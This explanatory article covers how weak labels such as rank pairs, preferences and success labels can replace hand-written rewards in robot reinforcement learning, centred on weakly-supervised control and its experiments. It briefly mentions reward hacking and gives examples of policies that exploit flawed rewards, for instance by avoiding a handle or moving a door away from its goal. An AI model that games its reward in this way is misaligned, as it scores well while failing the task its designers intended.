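# Weak labels as a substitute for hand-designed rewards in robot learning

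## Why robot rewards are hard to write and what can replace them

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A rule called the reward function scores the result of the robot's actions, and training adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the total score. Writing this rule for a robot that handles physical objects in front of a camera takes expert time and often goes wrong.

An alternative is to collect weak labels, which are coarse judgements that are easy to give but carry less information than an exact measurement, a demonstration or a full reward. Someone who could not write a reward function for opening a door can still say which of two photographs shows the door wider open. Weakly-supervised control, the method of *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020), turns such comparisons of single properties into goals and rewards. *Breadcrumbs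 to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons from untrained people to steer a robot's exploration. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained one general-purpose reward model, a network that outputs a reward for new observations, on over a million recorded trajectories (stretches of behaviour).

### States, actions, policy and reward

Take a robot arm in front of a closed door, with a camera pointed at both. The state is the full condition of the scene at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, how far the handle has turned, how far the door has swung. The camera delivers only an image of that state, an observation. An action is one command to the motors. Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, trained two real arms to pull a door open and sent them commands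 20 times a second. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, and the reward is the number r that the reward function returns at each step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.98, the value Gu and colleagues used, a reward five seconds (100 steps) away counts for about 13% of an immediate one.

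The reward is the only part of this loop that refers to doors, so the same algorithm with a reward for closing the door will train a robot to close it. As Torne and colleagues point out, the reward function both determines which behaviour counts as best and guides the robot's exploration towards it. A reward function that does one of these well often does the other badly.

### Sparse rewards give too little signal

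The simplest reward for the door is 1 if the door is open and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward sparse because it is the same at almost every step. It defines the task clearly and is easy to write once something can detect whether the door is open. In *BEE* (2026), a system for training real robots, the reward for charging a phone, hanging up a snack or placing a bowl is 0 until the task is complete, then 1.

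The difficulty is finding the first success. In the simulated version of Gu and colleagues' task, the latch releases only after the handle has turned about 60 degrees, so the arm has to hook the handle, turn it and then pull. An untrained policy moves more or less at random and almost never does all of this in order, so almost every attempt returns 0. An attempt that turned the handle halfway scores the same as one that never touched it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that a success signal at the end cannot separate actions that advance the task from actions that change nothing or undo earlier progress.

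In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on a toy problem. The learner sees a string of n bits, flips one bit per step, and receives −1 at every step until the string matches a target. A standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits. The researchers argue that such an algorithm is bound to fail above 40 bits, where there are over a trillion possible strings, because it will never see any reward other than −1.

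Sparse rewards are still common. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) identifies many recent robot-learning papers that use no other kind. Sparse rewards work much better when the policy already succeeds occasionally. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) first trained a door-opening humanoid with methods that included a long, hand-written reward function, until its camera-based policy succeeded in 50–70% of simulated attempts. Further training, mainly on a binary success signal, raised that to 81–86%.

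### Dense rewards invite errors

A dense reward pays at every step for getting closer. For the door, Gu and colleagues wrote:

r = −c₁·d(hand, handle) + c₂·[d₀ − d(door now, door open)] − c₃·‖u‖²

Here d measures distance. The first term penalizes the distance between the robot's hand and the handle. The second rewards the robot for bringing the door's orientation closer to that of an open door, and the constant d₀ makes this term zero while the door is shut. The third penalizes large motor commands u. An engineer picks the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃.

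With this reward, the two arms learned the task in about two and a half hours and then opened the door in 20 out of 20 trials. During training, though, learning stalled at a reward near 0, with the hook close to the handle and the door still shut. The reward was near 0 because the first two terms of the formula vanish when the hand is at the handle of a closed door.

Harder versions of the task need longer formulas. *DoorGym* (2019), a simulated benchmark, adds terms for hand orientation and knob angle. Xue and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk up to a door, grasp the handle, open the door and pass through, using a reward with 33 weighted terms spread over six stages. The weights range in size from 1,000, for a termination penalty, down to 0.00001, for a penalty on joint acceleration. The policy still "unlearned" grasping and avoided the handle, because a clumsy first grasp brought penalties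 for collisions and excessive motor torque. The team solved this outside the reward function, by restarting many simulated attempts from saved moments late in the task, and training failed without those restarts.

Shorter formulas can fail in the same way. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a family of rewards based on the distance between an object and its target, on three simulated tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it. None of these rewards led to a solution of any task. In some runs the robot learned not to touch the box, because pushing it in the wrong direction earned less reward than doing nothing. They also note that the formula adds up distances along the way, while success depends only on where the object ends up. The same kind of mismatch can lead to reward hacking, in which a robot scores highly on the reward it is given but fails the intended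 task.

One known safeguard is potential-based shaping, which *Beyond Pixels* (2026) states as follows. Keep the sparse reward R and add the change in a "potential" φ, a score for how promising a state is:

R′ = R + γ·φ(next state) − φ(state)

Any policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. For example, if φ is the door angle and γ is 1, opening the door by 10 degrees adds as much reward as closing it by 10 degrees removes, so the robot gains nothing by swinging it back and forth. But this guarantee applies only to the optimal policy. A bad φ can still steer exploration in the wrong direction, and someone still has to supply φ.

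### Computing a reward from pixels needs extra sensors

The formulas above depend on quantities such as the handle's position and the door's angle, which a simulator stores but a camera does not provide. The sparse reward has the same problem, because it defines "open" by a threshold on the door's angle, which *DoorGym* sets at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

On real hardware, researchers have usually added a sensor to measure the reward. Gu and colleagues attached an inertial measurement unit, a small device that reports orientation, to the back of the door in their experiment. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) replaced such a sensor with a network that computes the reward from images, but its experimenters still instrumented the door to get a true reward for comparison. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021)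 gives the example of using motion capture to time a walking robot, and describes scoring a real-world task as a perception problem in its own right.

A sensor for one door costs little, but Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that the expense grows because every new task needs its own instruments, from accelerometers on doors to thermal cameras for tracking liquids. Engineers could instead program a vision system to extract the door angle from the image, but Singh, Yang and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of learning from pixels, which was to avoid building such a system. Engineers still build these systems where the task allows. In *BEE*, the reward for aligning a cloth comes from software that outlines the cloth and its target area in the image and measures their overlap, a method that would not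 work for a door.

### Goals in place of rewards

Training the robot on many goals at once removes part of the difficulty. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one policy takes a goal g as an extra input and learns to reach whatever goal it receives. For example, the same policy pulls a door further when given the goal "door at 60 degrees" than when given "door at 30 degrees".

The reward can then be sparse and generic, with 1 if the state matches g and 0 otherwise. That alone would bring back the problem of long runs of zero reward. Hindsight relabelling avoids this by reusing a failed attempt as if a state it did reach had been the goal. Suppose the goal was 60 degrees and the door stopped at 20, so the attempt earned 0. The same movements earn 1 when the attempt is stored a second time with 20 degrees as the goal.

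The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the door physically responds. It requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. With relabelling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could solve the bit-flipping problem for up to 50 bits, compared with 13 before. Using binary rewards alone, their simulated arm went from solving none of the three tasks to solving all of them almost perfectly.

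Two problems remain for a robot with a camera. The first is checking whether it has reached a goal, which was trivial in those experiments because the simulator supplied the object's position. When the goal is a photograph of an open door, the robot needs a measure of distance between images, which *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* notes is hard to define. For example, dimming the lights can change more pixels than opening the door does. The second is exploration. A robot that has only moved around in front of a closed door can relabel its attempts only with closed-door goals, and Torne and colleagues found that relabelling alone often explores too little to reach the target. Somebody has to indicate which properties of the scene matter, or which of the states reached so far look promising, and people can do both by answering simple questions.

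### The kinds of weak label

| Label | Question about the door | Form of the answer | What a network learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank pair | In which of these two images does the door stand wider open? | One of the two images, for one named property | An encoding of images with a coordinate that follows the property; goals and distances come from that coordinate |
| Closer-to-goal comparison | Which of these two states is closer to the goal, an open door? | One of the two states | A score for closeness to the goal, which guides exploration |
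| Trajectory preference | Which of these two clips shows better door opening? | First, second or tie | A reward model |
| Success label | Is the door open in this image? | Yes or no | A classifier whose estimated probability of success supplies the reward |
| Progress label | How far along is the task at this moment? | A number from 0 to 1, or a grade | A reward model that scores each moment of an attempt |

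A rank pair concerns one factor of variation, a property of the scene that can change from image to image, such as door angle, object position or lighting. It does not show whether a wider opening is good. The other four labels are judgements of a single state or a whole stretch of behaviour. Labels do not have to come from a person. Liang and colleagues compute progress labels from each frame's position in a successful demonstration. Frame t of T gets the value t/T, so the fourth frame of eight is labelled half done. This rule does not work for failed attempts, because progress in them can rise and fall.

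Researchers disagree about which kind of question is easiest for people to answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and found that, in some domains, people could compare clips more easily than score them. Singh and colleagues counter that comparing trajectories is often the harder task, especially early in training, when every attempt may be equally bad. They ask for yes-or-no answers instead.

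### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison is not yet a number that a robot can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred. For items A and B with scores R(A) and R(B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

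For a trajectory preference, R(A) is the sum of the reward model's outputs over all steps of clip A. For a closer-to-goal comparison, R(A) is the closeness score of a single state. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, it is 88%. Christiano and colleagues note that this is similar to chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

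Training runs the formula backwards, from answers to scores. Let y be 1 if the annotator chose A, 0 if the annotator chose B, and 0.5 for a tie, the coding that *PrefMoE* (2026) uses for robot preferences. The network adjusts its scores to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

Loss = −[y·log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y)·log P(B preferred to A)]

Suppose the network scores A one point above B. If the annotator picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training changes the scores more. When many annotators judge the same pair and 73% choose A, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 1. The size of the gap therefore reflects how often people agree, not how much better A is.

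When everybody always chooses clip A over clip B, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between their scores grows. Christiano and colleagues limited this partly by assuming that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%. The formula also doesn't determine the zero point of the scores, since adding 10 to every clip's score changes no probability. They therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

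## How comparisons of single properties become goals and rewards

Weakly-supervised control uses rank pairs, such as pairs of door images compared by how wide the door is open, to train a policy in two phases. Phase 1 trains an encoder, a network that converts a camera image into a few numbers, one for each labelled property. Phase 2 trains a goal-conditioned policy whose goals and rewards are expressed in those numbers. Lisa Lee, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced the method in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*.

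### The problem

The method starts from a set of image pairs (s₁, s₂), each with a label y that has one binary entry for each of K factors of variation:

yₖ = 1 if fₖ(s₁) < fₖ(s₂), otherwise 0

Here fₖ(s) is the true value of factor k in image s. The robot never receives this value. Suppose the two factors are door angle and brightness. If the first image shows the door at 20 degrees in bright light and the second shows it at 50 degrees in dim light, the label is (1, 0).

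The user also supplies a list I of the factors that matter for the later tasks, in this case only the door angle. During training the robot can take any number of actions, but it gets no rewards or further labels. At test time it receives a goal image and has to bring the factors in I to their values in that image. The other factors can take any value, so a goal image taken in the evening can still be used in the morning.

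Lee and colleagues used 256 or 512 labelled images for each of their simulated tasks, in which an arm pushes objects, picks them up or opens a door. 512 images can be paired in 130,816 ways, but the method needs labels for only a small fraction of those pairs.

### Why the encoder needs labels

The encoder should produce a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate changes with only one factor. Opening the door, for example, should change the door coordinate but not the brightness coordinate.

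Unlabelled images are not enough to find such coordinates. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) discusses a theoretical result that rules this out in general, because many encodings describe the same images equally well. Any success without labels therefore depends on the assumptions built into the network. For example, one encoding might use the coordinates "angle" and "brightness", and another "angle plus brightness" and "angle minus brightness". Both keep all the information, and if angle and brightness vary independently and follow the same bell curve, so do their sum and difference, up to a change of scale.

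A rank label distinguishes the two. Suppose image A has angle 0.2 and brightness 0.9, while image B has angle 0.6 and brightness 0.1. The "angle plus brightness" coordinate is 1.1 for A and 0.7 for B, which ranks A higher. But the annotator marked the door in B as open wider, so this coordinate cannot be the one for door angle.

### Phase 1: training the encoder

For this phase, Lee and colleagues adopted a method that trains three networks, from *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

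The generator G turns a list z of K random numbers, called latents, into an artificial camera image. Each latent comes from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The discriminator D receives two images and a label and estimates whether they came from the real labelled set or from the generator. The encoder e reverses the generator by estimating the latents from an image.

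In each round of training, the program draws two lists of latents, z₁ and z₂, and generates an image from each. It labels the pair by comparing the latents. The first entry of the label is 1 if the first number in z₁ is smaller than the first number in z₂. The discriminator learns to tell these artificial pairs from real ones, and the generator learns to make the artificial pairs indistinguishable from the real ones.

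Training the generator against the discriminator ties each latent to the property described by the corresponding label entry. Suppose the first entry of the real labels concerns door angle, but the generator uses its first latent to control brightness. Then the door angles in an artificial pair are unrelated to the label, whereas in real pairs they always agree with it. The discriminator can use this difference to tell artificial pairs from real ones until the generator uses the first latent for door angle.

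The discriminator's structure makes such disagreements easy to detect. In the code that Google Research published for the method, the network processes each image separately and outputs one number o for how realistic it is, plus one number hₖ for each factor. The score of a pair is

score = o₁ + o₂ + Σₖ ±(hₖ of image 1 − hₖ of image 2)

where the label sets each sign. Suppose the door-angle numbers are 2.0 and 0.5. A label that agrees with this order adds 1.5 to the score, and the opposite label subtracts 1.5.

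The encoder trains only on generated images. Their latent coordinates are known exactly because the program sampled them, whereas nobody has measured the coordinates of real photographs. The supply of generated images is also unlimited, which helps when the real set has only a few hundred. After 100,000 training steps, Lee and colleagues discarded the generator and the discriminator, because the robot doesn't need to produce images or test their realism. They kept the encoder, which converts camera images to coordinates, and did not train it further.

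The Google Research code includes a simpler option that drops the generator and discriminator and trains the encoder directly, so that the difference between two images' coordinates predicts the label. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, applied to one factor at a time. However, Shu and colleagues' mathematical guarantees cover only methods that match the distribution of the real labelled pairs, as the three-network version tries to do.

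Robot images also violate an assumption that standard test sets satisfy. According to Lee and colleagues, the original work assumed that every combination of factors appears equally often. In a physical scene, an object cannot stay in mid-air unless the gripper holds it, so the object's height and the gripper's position are correlated in the data. As a result, the encoders that Lee and colleagues trained were imperfect, but they still sped up learning considerably.

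### Two errors in the printed loss

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* prints the training objectives as follows, where E stands for an average:

- D minimises E[D(s₁, s₂, y)] + E[1 − D(G(z₁), G(z₂), y_fake)]
- G maximises E[D(G(z₁), G(z₂), y_fake)]
- e maximises E[e(z | G(z))], the probability it assigns to the true latents

The text adds that "y_fake = 0 are fake labels". Anyone who implemented this literally would run into trouble twice.

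The constant label is the more serious problem. Two independent draws are equally likely to come in either order, so a label that is always 0 carries no information about the latents, and nothing would make the first latent correspond to door angle. The discriminator could also recognise every pair with a 1 in its label as real without using the images. In Shu and colleagues' theorem, the label of a generated pair comes from comparing that pair's own latents. The Google Research code does the same, drawing z₁, z₂ and y_fake together. That code uses zeros as the discriminator's target output for generated pairs, and the 0 in the printed formula is probably this target, written in place of the label by mistake.

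The other error is a reversed sign. Minimising the first line pushes D down on real pairs and up on generated ones. The generator also pushes D up on generated pairs, so the two networks would not compete. The code trains the discriminator towards 1 on real pairs and 0 on generated pairs, which corresponds to maximising the first line.

The encoder's line had a similar mistake in the manuscript of *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, which minimised the encoder's objective. A NeurIPS reviewer objected, and the published version maximises it. The other two errors remained in print. They probably did not affect the experiments, because the trained encoders followed the labelled factors, and training on a constant label could hardly have produced that result.

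### Phase 2: training the policy

The second phase uses the encoder to propose goals and compute rewards. In the full algorithm below, e_I(s) is the encoder's output on image s, restricted to the coordinates on the user's list.

1. Train the encoder on the labelled pairs and freeze it.
2. Encode every image in the labelled set, and note the smallest and largest value of each chosen coordinate.
3. Pick a goal z_g for the next attempt. Either draw each chosen coordinate uniformly between its smallest and largest value, or encode an image from the robot's past experience.
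4. Run the policy with this goal for a fixed number of steps (100 for the door). Store each step as an image, an action, the next image and the goal.
5. Store further copies of these steps with a different goal, which is either a fresh uniform draw or the encoding of a state from later in the same attempt.
6. Take a random batch of stored steps, compute the reward of each, and update the policy.
7. Repeat from step 3.

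The reward in step 6 is the negative squared distance between the next image and the goal, in the chosen coordinates only:

r = −‖e_I(next image) − z_g‖²

Step 5 is hindsight relabelling with an extra source of goals. In the experiments, 20% of the training goals were later states from the same attempt, and another 20–50%, depending on the task, were drawn uniformly. The program can assign any goal to any stored step because it can recompute the reward from the formula.

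The policy still needs information about the full scene. To open a door, for example, it needs the position of the robot's hand, which is not on the user's list. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the policy a 256-number encoding of the whole image from a separate network, trained without labels, and used the labelled coordinates only for goals and rewards.

At test time, the user provides a photograph of the door at the desired angle. The encoder converts the photograph to coordinates, and the program keeps only those on the list. The policy then acts with the remaining coordinates as its goal, which requires no reward at this stage.

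### A door in numbers

Suppose the door coordinate ranges from −2.0 for a closed door to 2.0 for a fully open one, and the goal is 0.9. An attempt that brings the door to 0.5 earns

r = −(0.5 − 0.9)² = −0.16

at that step. The closed door earned −(−2.0 − 0.9)² = −8.41, and moving on to 0.8 would earn −0.01. Every movement of the door changes the reward, so the robot gets a dense signal although nobody measured an angle or wrote a formula for this door.

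Suppose the door moves from 0.1 to 0.3 in one step of the attempt, and the attempt ends at 0.5. The reward for this step is −0.36 with the original goal of 0.9, −0.04 when the step is relabelled with the final state as the goal, and −2.25 when it is relabelled with a random goal of −1.2, an almost closed door. The same movement thus provides training data for three goals.

These coordinates should not be read as angles, because the labels give only an order and the spacing comes from the bell curve of the latents. A reviewer of *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* raised a related concern, which has some substance, that the phase 1 loss has nothing to do with distance and so its coordinates may not suit a reward based on distance. If the labelled images cover a 90-degree range evenly and the generator reproduces them perfectly, coordinate 0 corresponds to 45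 degrees, 1 to about 76 degrees and 2 to about 88 degrees. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 then cover about 31 and 12 degrees, but count as the same distance in the reward. With a single factor this does little harm, since the reward is still highest at the goal and falls steadily on either side. With two or more factors, it can change which compromise the robot makes when it cannot reach all the goal values.

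### The same reward in an ordinary autoencoder

The usual way to get coordinates from images without labels is to train an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The numbers therefore encode whatever helps to reproduce the pixels, including the lighting.

Suppose such a network happens to produce one coordinate for the door and one for brightness. The goal photograph has door 0.9 and brightness 0.2, but today the brightness is 0.8. With the door at 0.5, the reward is

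r = −[(0.5 − 0.9)² + (0.8 − 0.2)²] = −(0.16 + 0.36) = −0.52

The robot cannot change the lights, so it receives a reward of −0.36 even when it places the door perfectly. If the light matched, leaving the door at 0.5 would give a higher reward, −0.16, even though the door would be in a worse position. Still, if the light stays constant during an attempt, so does this penalty, and opening the door to 0.9 remains the best the robot can do.

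The problem is worse when a coordinate mixes the two factors, which nothing in the autoencoder's training prevents. Suppose the only coordinate is the sum of the door and brightness values. The goal is then 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the current state is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, for a reward of −0.04. The robot can raise this to the maximum of 0 by pushing the door back to 0.3, which is farther from the goal position of 0.9. In weakly-supervised control, with an accurate encoder, the reward with the door at 0.5 is −0.16 under any lighting.

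### HER, RIG and SkewFit

Lee and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones that also train goal-conditioned policies without a hand-written reward for each task. The methods differ mainly in where their goals come from and how they measure distance.

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), Andrychowicz and colleagues' original form of hindsight relabelling, takes substitute goals from states visited later in the same attempt and relies on known object positions. Lee and colleagues had only images, so they had to modify HER. Their version also draws goals from an autoencoder's coordinates and uses distance in those coordinates as the reward, so it closely resembles RIG.

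*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) introduced RIG, short for reinforcement learning with imagined goals. RIG uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder trained with a penalty that pulls the encodings of all images towards a standard normal distribution. A random draw from that distribution usually corresponds to a plausible image, so the robot can "imagine" a goal by drawing random numbers and practise reaching it. The reward is the negative distance between the current encoding and the goal. For relabelling, Nair and colleagues took half the goals from such draws and half from later states of the same attempt, because states from a single attempt offer too little variety. They found that distances in a plain autoencoder, which lacks the penalty, often led to no meaningful behaviour.

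An imagined goal may be impossible to reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) says RIG's key limitation is its assumption that the robot can reach every state in the data at any time. For example, a robot in a dim room cannot reach a goal that includes bright light. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) adds that some sampled goals are physically implausible. Weakly-supervised control avoids the lighting problem by leaving brightness out of the goal, but if a user lists the positions of two objects, uniform sampling will sometimes put both in the same place.

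A robot that has mostly seen a closed door will mostly generate goal images of closed doors. *Skew-Fit* (2019) counters this by giving rare states more weight when training the image model, which pushes the goals towards an even spread over all valid states. With this method, a real robot learned to open a door with a 95% success rate and no reward from a person.

Spreading practice evenly over all states can still waste some of it, because a state may be rare only in its lighting or in the position of an irrelevant object. The hardest pushing task in Lee and colleagues' experiments has nine factors: two coordinates for the hand, two for each of three objects, and the light. If each factor had ten levels, there would be a billion combinations. The user lists only the two coordinates of the blue object, which leaves 100 combinations.

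| Method | Where practice goals come from | What the reward measures |
|---|---|---|
| HER (original form) | Given goals, plus states reached later in the same attempt | Whether the known state matches the goal |
| RIG | Random draws from the VAE's normal distribution, plus later states | Distance in all VAE coordinates |
| SkewFit | An image model that gives rare states extra weight, plus later states | Distance in all VAE coordinates |
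| Weakly-supervised control | Uniform draws over the chosen coordinates, encoded past images and later states | Distance in the chosen coordinates only |

To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues first trained the VAEs of the three competing methods on the same images they had labelled for their own method, but without the labels.

### One labelled set, many tasks

A rank label compares how far open the door is without marking either position as better, so the same labels can be used for opening the door, closing it or stopping it at any angle. For each task, the same policy receives a different value of z_g. A trajectory preference such as "this clip shows better door opening" applies to only one task, so teaching the robot to close the door requires new preference labels.

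The same labels can also be used with a different list of factors. If annotators compared the positions of both the blue and the red object, a user can train one policy to move the blue object and later another to move the red one. The robot has to practice again to learn the second policy, but it needs no new labels and uses the same encoder.

This flexibility has limits. Shu and colleagues note that rank pairs work only for one-dimensional factors with a natural order, such as height or brightness, and not for object type. The goal also specifies only the final state, so a robot that slams the door to 60 degrees ends as close to the goal as one that eases it there. Finally, someone has to decide which properties to label and which to put on the list, and a poor choice can mislead the robot. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may take expertise, but they expect it to take much less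 than writing rewards or giving demonstrations.

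## What the experiments with property comparisons found

In simulation, weakly-supervised control learned to reach image goals faster than three earlier methods that use no labels. Lee and colleagues also trained an encoder on photographs of a real robot, but it was less accurate than in simulation, and they did not use it to train a policy.

### The tasks

The simulated pushing, lifting and door tasks use a Sawyer, a single robot arm with a gripper. Lee and colleagues took environments built for RIG and made them harder. In some versions, one or two distractor objects lie on the table and only the blue object's position counts. In others, the lighting changes at random before each attempt, or the table and the object are given random colours. There are twelve versions in all. The robot receives both the scene and the goal as colour images of 48 by 48 pixels.

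A program generated and labelled the 256 or 512 training images for these tasks. It drew a random value for each factor, corrected impossible combinations such as overlapping objects, and rendered the scene in the simulator. It computed the rank labels from the true values, so they contained no errors. The images also showed the door at many angles before the robot had ever opened it. Every method in the comparison had this advantage, but a real robot would not unless someone moved the door to those positions and photographed it.

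At test time, each policy received goal images from a separate set of 512. The measure was the true final distance, either between the blue object and its goal position or between the door's angle and the goal angle. All methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and each result averages five training runs with different random seeds.

### Labels or the choice of factors

Lee and colleagues report the main comparison as learning curves, which plot performance against training steps. Weakly-supervised control learned faster than HER, RIG and SkewFit, and its lead was largest in the more complex scenes. We would expect this if the other methods waste practice on irrelevant variation.

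The labels might also have helped simply by adding information. To check this, the researchers tested SkewFit+pred, a variant of SkewFit whose autoencoder is also trained to predict the exact value of every factor from its encoding. Exact values contain more information than rankings, yet SkewFit+pred did worse than weakly-supervised control. Lee and colleagues conclude that a method has to separate relevant from irrelevant factors to make good use of weak labels.

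But the comparison changes two things at once. SkewFit+pred still draws its goals from all the autoencoder's coordinates, whereas weakly-supervised control uses only those on the user's list. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* asked whether the improvement came from the disentangled coordinates or just from the user naming the relevant factors. The published comparisons lack a useful test, an encoder trained on exact values and restricted to the same list. If that encoder did equally well, it would show that much of the benefit comes from the user's list, though rank pairs would still be worth having because they need no measurements.

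### Goals matter more than distances

Lee and colleagues built a hybrid that takes its practice goals from SkewFit but measures the reward in the labelled coordinates, to test whether those coordinates help more as practice goals or as a measure of distance. The hybrid did slightly better than plain SkewFit in harder tasks, such as pushing among three objects, but worse than the full method. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the choice of practice goals, probably because a more accurate reward helps little if the robot is practising the wrong things.

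They ran the hybrid with and without the autoencoder's distance added to the reward, and reported the better version for each task. The better version included this distance for tasks with one or two objects but not for tasks with three, which suggests that adding it hurt performance on the three-object tasks.

Lee and colleagues conclude that both uses are crucial. The experiment supports this for the goals, but nobody tested the opposite hybrid, with labelled goals and the autoencoder's distance. Separately, they compared learned and true distances at every step of the trained policies' attempts. The labelled distance followed the true distance more closely than SkewFit's did, especially with two or three objects.

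### How well the coordinates follow the true factors

The researchers also checked the encoder directly by measuring the Pearson correlation between each coordinate and the true value of its factor. A correlation of 1 means the two lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For the unlabelled autoencoder, they used whichever coordinate correlated best with the factor.

With three objects and steady lighting, Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.96 for the blue object's x position and 0.92 for its y position, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's correlations were much higher with a single object, at 0.78 and 0.65.

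Part of this collapse may be due to the small size of the autoencoder's encoding. In the pushing tasks, it had only four coordinates, because SkewFit, RIG and HER worked best with a small encoding. The three-object scene has eight factors, so four coordinates cannot represent each one separately. The autoencoder still followed the x position of the robot's hand at 0.95, but nothing in its training marks the blue object as more important than the others.

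Because an accurate encoder does not guarantee accurate control, the researchers gave the trained policies a range of goal values and recorded where the blue object ended up. With three objects, the correlation between goal and final position was 0.78 for x and 0.89 for y, compared with 0.44 and 0.38 for SkewFit. The SkewFit averages are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of more than ±1. With two objects, the x correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 are too close to show which method is better.

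### How many labels, and how many mistakes

The table below shows how the encoder's accuracy depends on the labels in the hardest pushing task, which has three objects and random lighting. All values are correlations for the blue object's position.

| Labels used to train the encoder | x position | y position |
|---|---|---|
| 128 pairs | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 256 pairs | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 512 pairs | 0.71 | 0.70 |
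| 1,024 pairs | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 4,096 pairs | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Noise test, 5% of labels wrong | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Noise test, 10% of labels wrong | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Lee and colleagues also trained policies with different numbers of labelled pairs. In this task, and in pushing a single object, weakly-supervised control needed at least 1,024 pairs to beat SkewFit. It needed 256 for lifting with random lighting and colours, and only 128 for the door with random lighting. The door angle is evidently easy to learn, as its correlation was 0.89 with 128 pairs and rose only to 0.92 with 4,096. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 1,024 pairs are enough for good performance on all the tasks.

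Each pair needs one answer per labelled factor, so 1,024 pairs with nine factors require 9,216 answers. Irrelevant factors do not need labels, however. The method still outperformed SkewFit without labels for factors such as hand position and lighting. Labelling only the blue object's two coordinates would take 2,048 answers.

The researchers say that 1,024 pairs give correlations of 0.8 or higher, but in the lifting task with random lighting and colours, they measured only 0.69 for the object's height with that many pairs. The correlation reached 0.80 only with 4,096 pairs, probably because the object lay on the table in most images. Height is one of the two coordinates that define the goal in this task.

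Some of the printed uncertainties in these results are clearly wrong. For lifting and the door, they increase by one per column, from ±1.00 to ±8.00, so they look like column numbers printed by mistake. The unlabelled autoencoder's row has the same fault. Its averages are also suspicious, because they lie between 0.00 and 0.02 for all nine factors, including the hand's x position, on which the autoencoder scored 0.95 under steady lighting.

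*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* tested the effect of noise by corrupting each label with a probability of 5% or 10% in pushing tasks with one, two and three objects. Averaged over all factors, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.87 at 5% noise and between 0.61 and 0.74 at 10%. The runs varied widely, with intervals of about ±0.3 for the blue object in the three-object task at 10% noise. At the same noise level, one of the distractors still had a correlation of about 0.85.

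Lee and colleagues call the encoder robust when 5% of labels are wrong, but they did not train policies on the noisy labels. In the table, the blue object's correlations at that error rate are about the same as with 512 correct pairs, and at 10% they are about the same as with 256. Neither number of pairs was enough to beat SkewFit in the hardest pushing task, so a 5% error rate could cancel the method's advantage there. The comparison is rough because they do not state how many pairs the noise test used.

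Random errors also differ somewhat from the errors people make. A careful annotator would mostly err on pairs that are nearly equal, where a wrong answer does little damage, but an annotator who misunderstood the question could make the same error repeatedly.

### Photographs of a real robot

The only test with human labels used a real Franka robot arm and five coloured blocks. Lee and colleagues took 1,285 photographs under various indoor lights and at different times of day, and kept 256 for testing. The arm often hid blocks from view, so they used two cameras and gave the encoder both images together. A person then compared the positions of the blocks, but not the lighting.

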